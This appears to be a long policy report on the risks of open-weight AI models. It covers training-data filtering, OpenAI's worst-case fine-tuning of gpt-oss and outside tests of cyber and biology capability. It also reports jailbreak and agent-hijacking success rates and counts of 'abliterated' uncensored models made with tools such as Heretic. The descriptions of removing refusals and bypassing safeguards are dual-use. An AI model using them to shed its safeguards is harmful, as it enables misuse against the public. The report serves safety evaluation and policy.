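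Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) propose a partial solution in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. Their method, GRAM, adds small removable modules to a model and directs most of what it learns about a sensitive subject into one of them. The developer can then keep the cybersecurity module for approved defenders on a hosted service and delete it from the published version. The team tested this in a model with 800 million parameters, with separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and an uncommon programming language. Deleting a module had about the same effect as filtering its subject out of the training data, and the resulting model withstood a small fine-tuning attack much better than a model that had undergone unlearning.

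GRAM also worked better than filtering when the labels were imperfect. When the team labelled only half of the training data, the filtered models performed as well on the subjects meant to be removed as an ordinary model trained with 85% of the computing power. The GRAM models performed only as well as one trained with 60%. This may be GRAM's most practical advantage, since no filter catches everything in trillions of words.

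Modules still can't separate two abilities that use the same knowledge. The published model would lose the cybersecurity module's defensive uses along with its offensive ones. The volunteers and small organisations that depend on open weights would be the least likely to get approval for the full version.

### Filtering in released models

Results from released models are less encouraging. Casper and colleagues report that OpenAI's worst-case testing of gpt-oss found the company's data filtering ineffective. OpenAI may have removed too little, or a larger model may have pieced the knowledge together from the remaining data. Outsiders can't easily tell which, because developers rarely report in model cards how much data they removed or how much effort they put into finding it.

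Developers of biological models have also filtered their training data. These models learn from protein or gene sequences instead of ordinary text, and developers usually publish their weights. The makers of ESM3-open and Evo 2 left many viruses out of the training data. Maiwald and colleagues, several of them from the UK AI Security Institute, tested this approach by training their own protein models with and without viral proteins.

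Filtering made the models worse at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins, with almost no loss on other proteins. The loss varied widely between viral families. In the largest, 3-billion-parameter model, the team could be confident of a loss only for the retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. Performance on the family that includes influenza hardly changed, perhaps because the model had learned enough from other proteins. An average over all viruses would have hidden these differences, so developers need to test each danger separately.

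Fine-tuning on the missing proteins then restored almost all of the lost performance. Even for the largest model, full recovery cost $47 to $79. The data may also be easier to get than for language models, since Maiwald and colleagues took the missing proteins from a standard scientific database.

### Whether the defences improve with scale

Leading models are far larger than any in these experiments, so it matters how the effect of filtering changes with model size. Several teams reported in 2026 that filtering has a greater effect on larger models. Rathi and Radford's largest model, trained on data filtered word by word, predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When they removed whole documents instead, the figure was about one-thirtieth. Roland and colleagues found the same trend in models from 50 million to 5 billion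 parameters. They suggest that small models mostly learn general patterns of language, which they can get from any text, while larger models learn more specialised facts and so lose more when those facts are filtered out.

A larger initial loss in performance does not necessarily take more data to reverse. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, removed documents about medicine from the training data of four models, then measured how much medical text it took for each to match a model trained on unfiltered data. The smallest model, with 113 million parameters, needed 130,000 tokens, while the largest, with 1.03 billion, needed 100,000.

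Glarou and Jaggi got a better trend by adding a second defence. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting a sample of the removed documents. The smallest model then needed about three times as much fine-tuning to recover as with filtering alone, and the largest about 20 times as much. The side effects were modest, although the largest model became somewhat worse at biology. Applying RMU to the filtered model after training raised the amount of fine-tuning needed by less than half.

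| Experiment | Largest model | Subject removed | Fine-tuning needed to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion parameters | Biology related to weapons | Substantial resistance up to about 300 million tokens, or about $50 |
| Maiwald and colleagues | 3 billion | Viral proteins | $47 to $79 |
| Glarou and Jaggi, filtering only | 1.03 billion | Medicine | 0.10 million tokens |
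| Glarou and Jaggi, both defences | 1.03 billion | Medicine | 2.09 million tokens |

The token counts are not directly comparable. Glarou and Jaggi stopped when a model could predict medical prose as well as an unfiltered one, which is probably easier than answering difficult questions about specific facts. Their models were also smaller and had less to relearn. Even so, 2.09 million tokens is tiny. At roughly six calculations per weight for each token, the attack on the largest model would take one modern data-centre processor about a minute. Twenty times a very small amount of computation is still very little, so the result matters mainly if the improvement continues in much larger models.

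Nobody has shown that these results carry over to leading models. Roland and colleagues say they have not verified their trends at the scale of leading models or tested the effect of the usual later stages of training. Most of these studies also used medicine or general virology in place of dangerous knowledge. These broad fields have plenty of labelled text, so the methods may work less well on a narrow set of dangerous techniques scattered through otherwise useful papers.

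### Research, practice and promises

Leading developers have studied these defences, and several have used filtering. Rathi and two of Roland's co-authors hold positions at Anthropic, which supplied computing power for the GRAM scaling experiments. Rathi and Radford write that most leading companies already do some basic filtering for safety. But in 2025 O'Brien and colleagues found that none of the company statements about filtering they reviewed gave precise details of what the company had removed, how much, or how it had checked the result.

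It is much less clear whether any leading developer has promised to filter the data for its future open-weight models. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* calls filtering one of the most durable defences and recommends combining it with others. Z.ai helped write the framework, but it includes no pledge by the company to filter the data for its next GLM model.

Companies have practical reasons to hesitate to use these safeguards. A developer may not discover that a filter has failed until the end of an expensive training run, and could then have to start again. A filter that removes too much will make the model worse at biology or medicine, which are abilities paying customers want. GRAM would remove the need to train a separate model for each group of users, but Roland and colleagues expect that building it into a commercial system would take significant effort and add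 complexity that companies may prefer to avoid.

A promise to filter training data would be easier to check than most safety commitments. Outsiders can't inspect a company's account bans or internal monitoring, but anyone with a model's weights and enough computing power can fine-tune it and measure how quickly the missing knowledge returns. Before release, a developer could commit to a minimum amount of fine-tuning needed to restore that knowledge, and independent testers could find out within days whether the model met that minimum.

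## Developers' worst-case tests before releasing weights

Anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model, so testing only the version a developer plans to publish gives a poor idea of what attackers could turn it into. Before release, the developer can fine-tune the model as an attacker would and test the result. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss-120b, which it published in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) describes how the company trained private copies to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, then compared them with models people could already use.

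OpenAI had publicly supported such tests before, telling NTIA that a rigorous assessment of open weights should cover a reasonable range of ways a malicious party could modify them.

### How OpenAI played the attacker

OpenAI imagined a technically skilled group with good equipment, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but unable to train a comparable model from scratch. OpenAI used reinforcement learning, which repeatedly rewards a model for successful answers, and the training software it uses for its own reasoning models.

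The team first rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests. The model then refused nearly no unsafe prompts and lost little general ability. The argument for release therefore depended on the limits of the model's abilities.

The team then tried to raise those limits. For biology, it trained the model to search the web and gave it specialist questions, including some about errors in laboratory protocols. For cybersecurity, it used 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which a player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program to find hidden text. OpenAI did not try this for the third danger in its framework, AI that speeds up AI research, because it judged the model far from the High threshold and thought fine-tuning was unlikely to get it there.

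The comparison models were three open-weight models from Chinese companies (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) and OpenAI's hosted model o3. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High in both fields. In biology, the team used a version of o3 that did not refuse requests, to approximate what attackers could get by working around the hosted model's safeguards.

### Close to experts in biology, weak at cyberattacks

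The four main biology tests covered different steps at which someone making a biological weapon might need help.

| Test | Expert scores | Fine-tuned gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|
| Long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above the experts |
| Multiple-choice questions on practical know-how that is hard to find in writing | 63% for a strong individual expert, 80% for the experts' most common answers | Between the two |
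| ProtocolQA, on errors in published laboratory protocols | Median of 42%, consensus of 54% | Below both |
| TroubleshootingBench, on errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% for a strong individual expert | Below |

The fine-tuned model scored one point above o3 on practical know-how and below it on the other three tests. OpenAI's model card puts o3 first on practical know-how, but its figures differ slightly because Wallace and colleagues used a nearly finished version of gpt-oss. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, helped run four further tests. On these, the fine-tuned model averaged about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a web browser.

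The cybersecurity training achieved much less. On professional-level challenges, the fine-tuned model scored three points below o3, and its gain over the original gpt-oss was within the margin of error. OpenAI also set up five simulated computer networks, and no model completed an attack on any of them unaided.

Most of the failures occurred because the model mismanaged its time, misused its tools or abandoned promising approaches too early, and had little to do with its knowledge of hacking. More attempts would help, but Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 per challenge to solve 75% of the professional challenges at least once. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching public code for flaws, but would probably attract attention by doing so on a live system.

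OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal body, concluded that the model had not reached High in either field.

### What outside reviewers changed

METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang reviewed OpenAI's method before release. OpenAI acted on 11 of their 22 recommendations, including nine of the 12 they had marked as most urgent. It added training on finding errors in protocols and replaced an outdated virology test. It also added a test based on unpublished protocols, since models may have seen published ones in training. It declined to rerun every test with better supporting software because it expected little further gain.

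METR (2025) made 17 of the recommendations, six of them urgent, and judged that OpenAI had fully carried out five of the urgent ones and partly carried out the sixth. In the sixth, METR asked for clear criteria for rating a model High. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, but did not tell METR what they were, how it had chosen them or how it had registered them.

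This omission matters because the decision was close. According to METR, o3 had already beaten OpenAI's expert scores on all four biology tests except ProtocolQA. The fine-tuned gpt-oss also fell short on ProtocolQA, but outsiders can't tell whether a better score would have stopped the release.

METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its review. It removed a reference to an unpublished draft at OpenAI's request, but says this did not change its conclusions. OpenAI also limited the review to suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days. The review improved the experiment, but METR did not assess whether publishing the weights was a good idea and had no say over the release.

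### From "below the threshold" to "safe to release"

OpenAI's threshold concerns severe harm, so a model below it can still be useful for ordinary crime. Someone who wants phishing emails needs only a model that writes competently and doesn't refuse, and OpenAI's experiment showed that an attacker could get one.

For severe harm, the result is only as reliable as OpenAI's imitation of an attacker. The test was demanding in several ways, because OpenAI had better training software than almost anyone else and more expertise than the novices covered by its biology threshold. A novice could not have assembled the same training data, but could download a copy of the model that a skilled group had fine-tuned.

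OpenAI may still have underestimated what attackers could do. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was fairly small and included no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software, and that they gave the model only basic tools. They also did not restore the biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out. This may not matter much, because gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability trained without the same filtering.

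Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, argues that developers often leave their assumptions about attackers vague, which makes test results hard to interpret. Zhang proposes that they specify in advance the attacker's technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. OpenAI was fairly clear about skill and money but did not say how long its attacker would keep trying.

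It also left out some downstream developers. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that extensively retrains the model for its own work and then publishes the new weights. The start-up might have more resources than OpenAI's attacker and, without intending harm, release a more dangerous model. OpenAI did not ask METR to consider this case.

Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators in February 2026 that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. A clean result can still be good evidence of safety if the test would probably have found a problem. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a well-funded attacker could push a model past the threshold. If the test would detect this weakness 80% of the time and never raises a false alarm, a clean result lowers the chance to about 5%. If the test would detect it only half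 the time, a clean result lowers the chance to about 11%. Whether 5% is low enough depends on how bad the harm would be and on whether the developer can correct a mistake.

Zhang notes that Anthropic made a similar admission that month about a hosted model, Claude Opus 4.6. After extensive testing, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that the model would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic could still tighten its filters or withdraw the model if new evidence appeared, which OpenAI could not do with gpt-oss after releasing its weights.

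#### Later tools and training

OpenAI's result applies to the attack methods of 2025, but people can keep the weights indefinitely. The model's abilities could rise with better software for running it as an agent, cheaper computing, or training data written by a stronger model. For cybersecurity, OpenAI tried training the model on successful solutions from a forerunner of o3 and saw no improvement, but solutions from a much stronger model might help.

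Most attackers with better tools would probably use them on a newer open-weight model. An old release therefore becomes less worrying over time, but only because later releases are more dangerous.

#### Comparison with other companies' models

OpenAI emphasized marginal risk more than it had in earlier releases, because it would have few ways to intervene after publishing the weights. It first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, and SecureBio found the fine-tuned gpt-oss generally stronger. Partway through the tests, other companies released Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, which lowered the marginal risk of gpt-oss even though its abilities had not changed. OpenAI then concluded that gpt-oss would not significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology.

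OpenAI fine-tuned its own model but not the others, which probably led it to overstate that risk. However, the comparison used only test scores, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that models also differ in how easy they are to run and fine-tune. Because gpt-oss-120b runs on a single data-centre processor, more people may be able to misuse it than a larger model with the same scores, so the comparison may have understated the risk in this respect. Wallace and colleagues also warn that a series of small increases could eventually take open-weight models past the High threshold, the compounding problem described earlier.

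#### Who decides

OpenAI chose the attacker's budget, the tests and the threshold, and its own staff judged the result. METR's review made a careless experiment less likely, but nobody outside the company could block the release. The weak point is that OpenAI did not disclose the threshold. If it published the threshold before testing, outsiders could at least check whether the company had followed it.

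The study's result was also favourable, so this case does not show whether an unfavourable one would have stopped OpenAI from releasing the weights. The Safety Advisory Group had good evidence for its conclusion by the standards of the time, but outsiders have to rely on OpenAI's own account of those standards.

### How the result reads in late 2026

Wallace and colleagues wrote in 2025 that every model they had evaluated was well below High in cybersecurity. OpenAI has since rated GPT-5.3-Codex High and Astra Critical. Open-weight models have improved quickly too. Amazon (2026) published the following scores when it released the weights of its Ergo model on 1 December. DeepSWE tests programming, and the two Terminal-Bench tests involve using a computer's command line.

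| Test | Kimi K3.1 Pro (open) | Ergo (open) | GPT-5.5 (hosted) | GPT-6 Astra (hosted) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | 77.9 | 74.2 | 69.2 | 71.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 63.3 | 46.2 | 13.1 | 58.3 |
| Terminal-Bench Science 0.1 | 35.7 | 21.3 | 6.3 | 67.9 |

Both open-weight models beat GPT-5.5, a later OpenAI model than GPT-5.3-Codex, on all three tests, although Astra was far ahead in science. None of these tests measures the ability to attack computer systems, so the scores do not show that either open-weight model would reach High. But gpt-oss had failed at cyberattacks mainly because it was poor at long tasks with tools, and newer models are much better at those. OpenAI's result for gpt-oss is therefore no reason to expect today's leading open-weight models to stay below High on the same test.

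OpenAI pointed out that gpt-oss handles only text, which makes it less useful for biology laboratory work that depends on images. That limitation has also weakened, because the French company Mistral built its Large 4 model to handle images as well.

Most developers can now pass a marginal-risk test more easily. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from Moonshot, had the best score of any open-weight model on eight of the nine public tests in Amazon's comparison. KIberblick's *Amazon Ergo* (2026) also puts Kimi ahead of Ergo, by 47 to 38 on an independent index. Amazon could apply OpenAI's reasoning to those scores and conclude that Ergo added little to the risk, even if Ergo were well past the High threshold, but it would still need biology and cyberattack tests to justify that conclusion. Moonshot could not use the same argument for a model that was ahead of the other open ones.

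If a maliciously fine-tuned copy of an open-weight model reaches the High capability threshold, the developer can do little except keep the weights private or retrain the model. Worst-case testing will therefore be a much more demanding commitment for the companies that now lead in open weights than it was for OpenAI in 2025.

### Whether the practice has spread

Wallace and colleagues write that before gpt-oss, developers usually estimated the risk of open-weight models from how often the released version refused unsafe prompts. They cite Google's first Gemma models and Meta's Llama 3 as examples. Such tests are reasonable for a hospital that plans to use the model as it is, but they are of little use for estimating what someone could do with the model after removing the refusals.

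In a framework published in November, Z.ai and Concordia AI recommend testing modified copies of a model. Z.ai reviewed GLM-5.3 before publishing its weights. The evidence does not show whether five other developers adopted OpenAI's practice.

| Model | Test of a maliciously modified version | Relevant evidence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI gpt-oss-120b | Yes, in biology and cybersecurity, besides tests of the released version | Published study, model card and METR's review |
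| Mistral Large 4 | Not established | Mistral promotes the model's coding and cyber-defence abilities |
| Amazon Ergo | Not established | Amazon's announcement compares its abilities with those of 12 other models |
| Moonshot Kimi K3.1 Pro | Not established | The strongest open-weight model on most of Amazon's public tests |
| Google Gemma 4 | Not established | For the first Gemma models, Google reported refusals by the released version |
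| Nvidia's open models | Not established | Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra scored 3.7 on DeepSWE in Amazon's comparison |

The "not established" entries make gpt-oss poor evidence of what the industry normally does. A company with that entry may still have run the test or published something about safety.

A missing test would also matter more for some of these models than for others. Nemotron 3 Ultra's low score on a programming test suggests that it would be of little use for complex cyberattacks, but that test doesn't measure its ability in biology. A missing test would matter most for Kimi K3.1 Pro, because it has the most general ability for attackers to build on of any open-weight model in Amazon's comparison.

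Mistral's release shows why the timing of a test matters. The company offered Large 4 as a hosted preview on 6 October and published the weights later that month. Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, reports that three weeks of extra training between the two releases raised the model's coding and cyber-defence scores. A worst-case test of the preview would therefore have covered a weaker model than the one people can download. Attack and defence need much of the same skill, so the higher defence score is a reason to repeat the test.

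Cost partly excuses developers who don't test. Few developers could match OpenAI's specialist data and training software, and fine-tuning a model with a trillion parameters is expensive. But any company that can train such a model can afford the cheaper half of the experiment, which is to remove the model's refusals and measure what it can then do. *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, free software from the research organisation FAR.AI, measures how much a model's dangerous abilities increase when its safeguards are removed. A developer can run it before release, and anyone with enough computing power can run it afterwards.

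## Outside tests of released open-weight models

Z.ai published no results on cyberattacks or refusals when it released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, so most of what the public knows about the model's risks comes from outsiders who tested it afterwards. The most detailed of these tests is *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

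A model's capability is separate from how often it refuses requests, so a criminal may get more use out of a weaker model that never refuses than a stronger one that usually refuses.

### How far open-weight models trail at cyberattacks

To measure capability lag, testers find the older hosted model that an open-weight model matches, then count the months between the two releases. In July 2026, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag for cyberattacks at 4 to 7 months. It had been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

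The lower end of that range comes from 70 short tasks that test particular skills, such as attacking websites or breaking encryption. Eighteen suit people with a technical background but little security experience, and eight require expert knowledge. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. Another Chinese open-weight model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

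The upper end comes from cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model must attack without help. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. UK AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has only a few ranges. A model with the necessary hacking skills may also stall because it handles long tasks badly.

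The research group Epoch AI reached a similar figure in October. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry measured the lag of Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, using an Epoch AI index built from about fifteen benchmarks. The benchmarks mostly measure how well a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. Lyptus Research had earlier estimated a lag of 5.7 months based on 291 tasks, according to The Decoder.

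| Estimate | What it rests on | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro on 70 tasks | 4 to 5 |
| UK AISI, cyber ranges | GLM-5.2 on simulated networks | Just under 7 |
| Lyptus Research | 291 tasks | 5.7 |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 on about fifteen benchmarks | 6 to 7 |

The estimates from UK AISI and Epoch AI overlap, and much of the difference between them probably comes from the tasks each group chose. Epoch AI's index concentrates on building attacks, while 43 of UK AISI's 70 short tasks are at the level of a newcomer or someone with up to three years' experience.

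Release timing probably also affects the lag between open-weight and hosted models. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the previous trend on Epoch AI's index. Until an open-weight model makes a similar jump, new open-weight releases can only match hosted models from before April, so the lag grows each month. GLM-5.2 came out two months after Mythos Preview, and GLM-5.3 came out later.

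Open-weight models lag less in general ability than in hacking. Epoch AI put the general lag at four months in May 2026, so using a general benchmark to predict when downloadable models will match a hosted model's hacking skills may give too early a date. Hardware also affects who can use open-weight models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises a 2025 estimate that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the best models within a year. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on data-centre processors, which an organised group can rent more easily than a casual misuser can.

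#### Price and private tests

UK AISI gave each model the same number of tokens, but open-weight models are much cheaper to run. At advertised prices, a full attempt at a cyber range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. For the price of one Opus attempt, an attacker could make about 70 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Extra attempts help if the model occasionally succeeds, but not if there is a step it can never complete. An attacker with a fixed budget may therefore be less than 4 to 7 months behind.

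CAISI also found that GLM-5.2's cyber ability was similar to that of Opus 4.6. It combined several benchmarks with a statistical method first developed for human exams. The method gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and estimates the chance of success as:

1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

This lets CAISI compare models that have taken somewhat different sets of tests. On its scale, a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. If one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points behind would solve it about 9% of the time.

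Outside tests can also check a developer's own claims. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in coding. On a software test that CAISI had kept private, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7%. GLM-5.2 also did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6. On a well-known public test, the gap to Opus 4.8 was smaller (75.3% against 87.1%), but its questions may have been in the models' training data.

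### What GLM-5.2 refuses

CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers without adding filters, as a private user might. It then gave the model 30 cyber requests that stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals.

When CAISI did not state a malicious purpose, however, GLM-5.2 never refused. CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved building attacks on known software flaws, and each task could run to 300 turns. Refusing all such work would hinder defenders, but criminals have no reason to announce their intentions, so a model that refuses only openly malicious requests will mostly stop careless criminals.

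GLM-5.2 also answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models in the comparison, though fewer than the other Chinese ones. CAISI measured whether the models complied and how much detail they gave, but not whether the answers were correct. The result is therefore evidence of weaker refusals, but gives little indication of how much the model would help someone make a biological weapon.

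According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, GLM-5.2 attempted every offensive cyber and biology task that SaferAI, a nonprofit, gave it. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber benchmark. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos concluded that the most capable models are not the ones that pose the most risk.

This is consistent with CAISI's results if GLM-5.2 responds mainly to a request's wording. The unfinished benchmark also shows why testers need to separate capability from refusal. Opus 4.7's refusals are good evidence that it would be difficult to misuse, but they don't measure its hacking ability.

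#### Hosted models that comply

The contrast between GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.7 does not hold for open-weight and hosted models in general. *Boiling the Frog* (2026) tested tool-using models in multi-turn conversations. In its cyberattack scenarios, the attack succeeded 25% of the time against both the open-weight Kimi K2.6 and Anthropic's hosted Claude Haiku 4.5, and 62% of the time against both the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro and Google's hosted Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. In scenarios about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, Kimi K2.6 had the lowest attack success rate, at 30%, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite reached 100%.

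How well a model refuses therefore depends heavily on its developer's training, however the model is released. The Next Web also reports that FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two hosted models, xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. xAI and Google can still fix these weaknesses, whereas Z.ai cannot fix copies of GLM-5.3 that have already been downloaded. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques bypassed that model's safeguards at least 64% of the time.

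GLM-5.2 did better at resisting agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document that the model will read while working for someone else. CAISI tried 31 publicly known attacks, and none succeeded. The model also withstood automated attempts to find new attacks for longer than the other open-weight models did, though not as well as the American hosted models. An honest business that installs GLM-5.2 to handle its email has good reason to keep this protection.

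### Kimi K3 and its successor

Moonshot's Kimi K3 is the best evidence that an open-weight model can seem more dangerous than it is. Moonshot launched it as a hosted model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July.

The institutes used ExploitBench, a set of 41 tasks based on real flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Each model received a vulnerable version of V8 and the patch that fixed the flaw, then tried to build the most powerful attack it could. The most severe outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target.

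| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading American hosted models |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary code execution, of 41 tasks | 0 | 20 on average |
| Overall ExploitBench score | 32.2% | 76.2% on average |
| Average progress through The Last Ones, of 32 steps | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete attacks on The Last Ones, of 10 attempts | 1 | 6 and 7 for the two best |

The 76.2% average comes from Shen (2026), *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. Kimi K3 could score 32.2% without ever achieving code execution because ExploitBench also gives credit for less severe steps, such as crashing the software or reading protected memory.

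In August, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open-weight models with near-leading cyber skills would probably make the threat grow significantly faster. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* cites Kimi K3's score of zero as a sign that such warnings may overstate the threat. The result supports that view for the hardest attacks. In July, someone trying to take over an up-to-date browser would have got much less help from Kimi K3 than from the best hosted models with their filters off.

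Kimi K3 might still be able to carry out such an attack despite the zero, since a model with a 7% chance of success on each task would fail all 41 about one time in twenty. ExploitBench also covers only one well-defended piece of software, and many criminals choose easier targets. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that it could attack small, poorly defended company networks on its own if someone first gave it access. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks in either test.

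Kimi K3 was also superseded in October, when Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro. Moonshot published the new model's weights in November. In December, UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared the two models on three new ranges with stronger security. Mythos 5 dates from June, so a comparable model became available to download about five months later. UK AISI judged that the lag had "broadly held", while the hacking ability of open-weight models had risen.

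AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that, on one of the ranges, Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. This difference is too small to show that either model is better. Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks, and the testers did not need a jailbreak.

The result is also relevant to a safety measure that Moonshot described publicly. According to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026), the company removed hacking data before it released the weights. This filtering did not keep Kimi K3.1 Pro below the level of a leading hosted model from June, perhaps because hacking relies so much on ordinary programming skill. The model might have been even more capable without the filtering, but UK AISI had no unfiltered version for comparison.

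### From test scores to real attacks

Testers often switch off a hosted model's external safeguards to measure what it can do. The American models' average of 20 code executions comes from such tests, so ordinary customers would probably achieve less. Comparing that average with Kimi K3's zero is a reasonable way to measure capability lag, but it exaggerates how much more a criminal could get from the hosted models.

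CAISI used different settings for its two kinds of test.

| Purpose of the test | Hosted American models | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Measure capability | External safeguards off, refusal training intact | No external safeguards, refusal training intact |
| Measure refusals | External safeguards on, as for the public | No external safeguards, refusal training intact |

The refusal tests therefore compare a hosted service, including its filters, with an open-weight model that has no filters. This comparison shows what an ordinary misuser would face, but not which model has better refusal training. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) describes a safety index that makes the same comparison. The index also gives models credit for answering harmless requests, because otherwise a model that refused everything would get the highest score.

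The capability tests differ from real attacks in ways that can make a model look more or less dangerous than it is. The Last Ones has no active defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a route through the network that its designers deliberately included, so a model that succeeds on it might fail against a company with a competent security team.

Newer ranges are more realistic. The three that UK AISI used for Kimi K3.1 Pro included up-to-date machines and live antivirus software. Neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 could complete UK AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, which has no deliberately planted attack route. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run with their cyber safeguards off. Some tests also use real software. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox's security fixes into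 working attacks before users received the update.

Other limitations of the tests make open-weight models look weaker than they are. UK AISI thinks it slightly underestimated their maximum ability because it made no special effort to improve their performance. An attacker may also let a model use more tokens than the testers did. In the Lyptus study, GPT-5.3-Codex could handle tasks that take a human 3.1 hours when it had two million tokens, and tasks that take a human 10.5 hours when it had ten million.

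CAISI tested only copies whose refusal training was intact, which is the tests' greatest limitation for open-weight models. It warned that people can remove refusals by means other than prompting, including abliteration, which edits the weights directly. The results therefore show only how easily someone could misuse GLM-5.2 through prompts.

If a model refuses 90% of malicious requests, but half of all malicious requests go to uncensored copies that refuse nothing, the refusal training stops only 45% of the total. If nine in ten go to uncensored copies, it stops 9%. With the same refusal score, the training could therefore be useful or almost worthless, depending on how many misusers find and run a modified copy.

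Capability scores are a better guide to modified copies than refusal tests, because a model can lose its refusals and keep most of its ability, as OpenAI found with gpt-oss. The scores may still understate the ability of a copy that someone has trained further on hacking or biology.

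## Counts of modified models and their uses

Refusal training protects less as more people who want to misuse a model find uncensored copies of it. Researchers have counted these copies on public websites several times since 2025. They know much less about how people use the copies, because most run on private machines that nobody monitors.

### How many uncensored models there are

*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), by the AI security company 10a Labs, gives the most detailed count. The company searched Hugging Face with 55 terms, some of them Chinese or Japanese, and went through the output of 15 prolific accounts. It found 17,727 candidate repositories (pages where people publish models or datasets), then used OpenAI's GPT-5 to sort them into five categories.

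| Category | Repositories, January 2024 to early March 2026 |
|---|---|
| Original uncensored models | 3,471 |
| Compressed copies of uncensored models | 8,164 |
| Mergers of uncensored models with others | 547 |
| Malicious datasets | 178 |
| False positives | 5,367 |

An "original" here is a model whose safeguards somebody deliberately removed. Removing them usually took some knowledge of how language models work internally until late 2025, when a free program called Heretic made it possible with a single command. People published about 89 originals a month in the 22 months before Heretic and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after it. The number of accounts producing them rose from roughly 640 to at least 1,055.

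WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), an NPR report, describes the same growth, from about 600 "abliterated" models on Hugging Face in 2024 to more than 6,000 in May 2026. Abliteration edits a model's weights to remove its refusals, and the tool Heretic can do this in a few minutes.

### Why deleting an original changes little

Most people who run a model at home use a compressed copy, which stores each weight less precisely. A model with eight billion weights takes up about 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, but only 4 gigabytes at 4 bits, which fits on an ordinary laptop. Each compressed copy is a complete model, so it keeps working even if the author or Hugging Face deletes the original.

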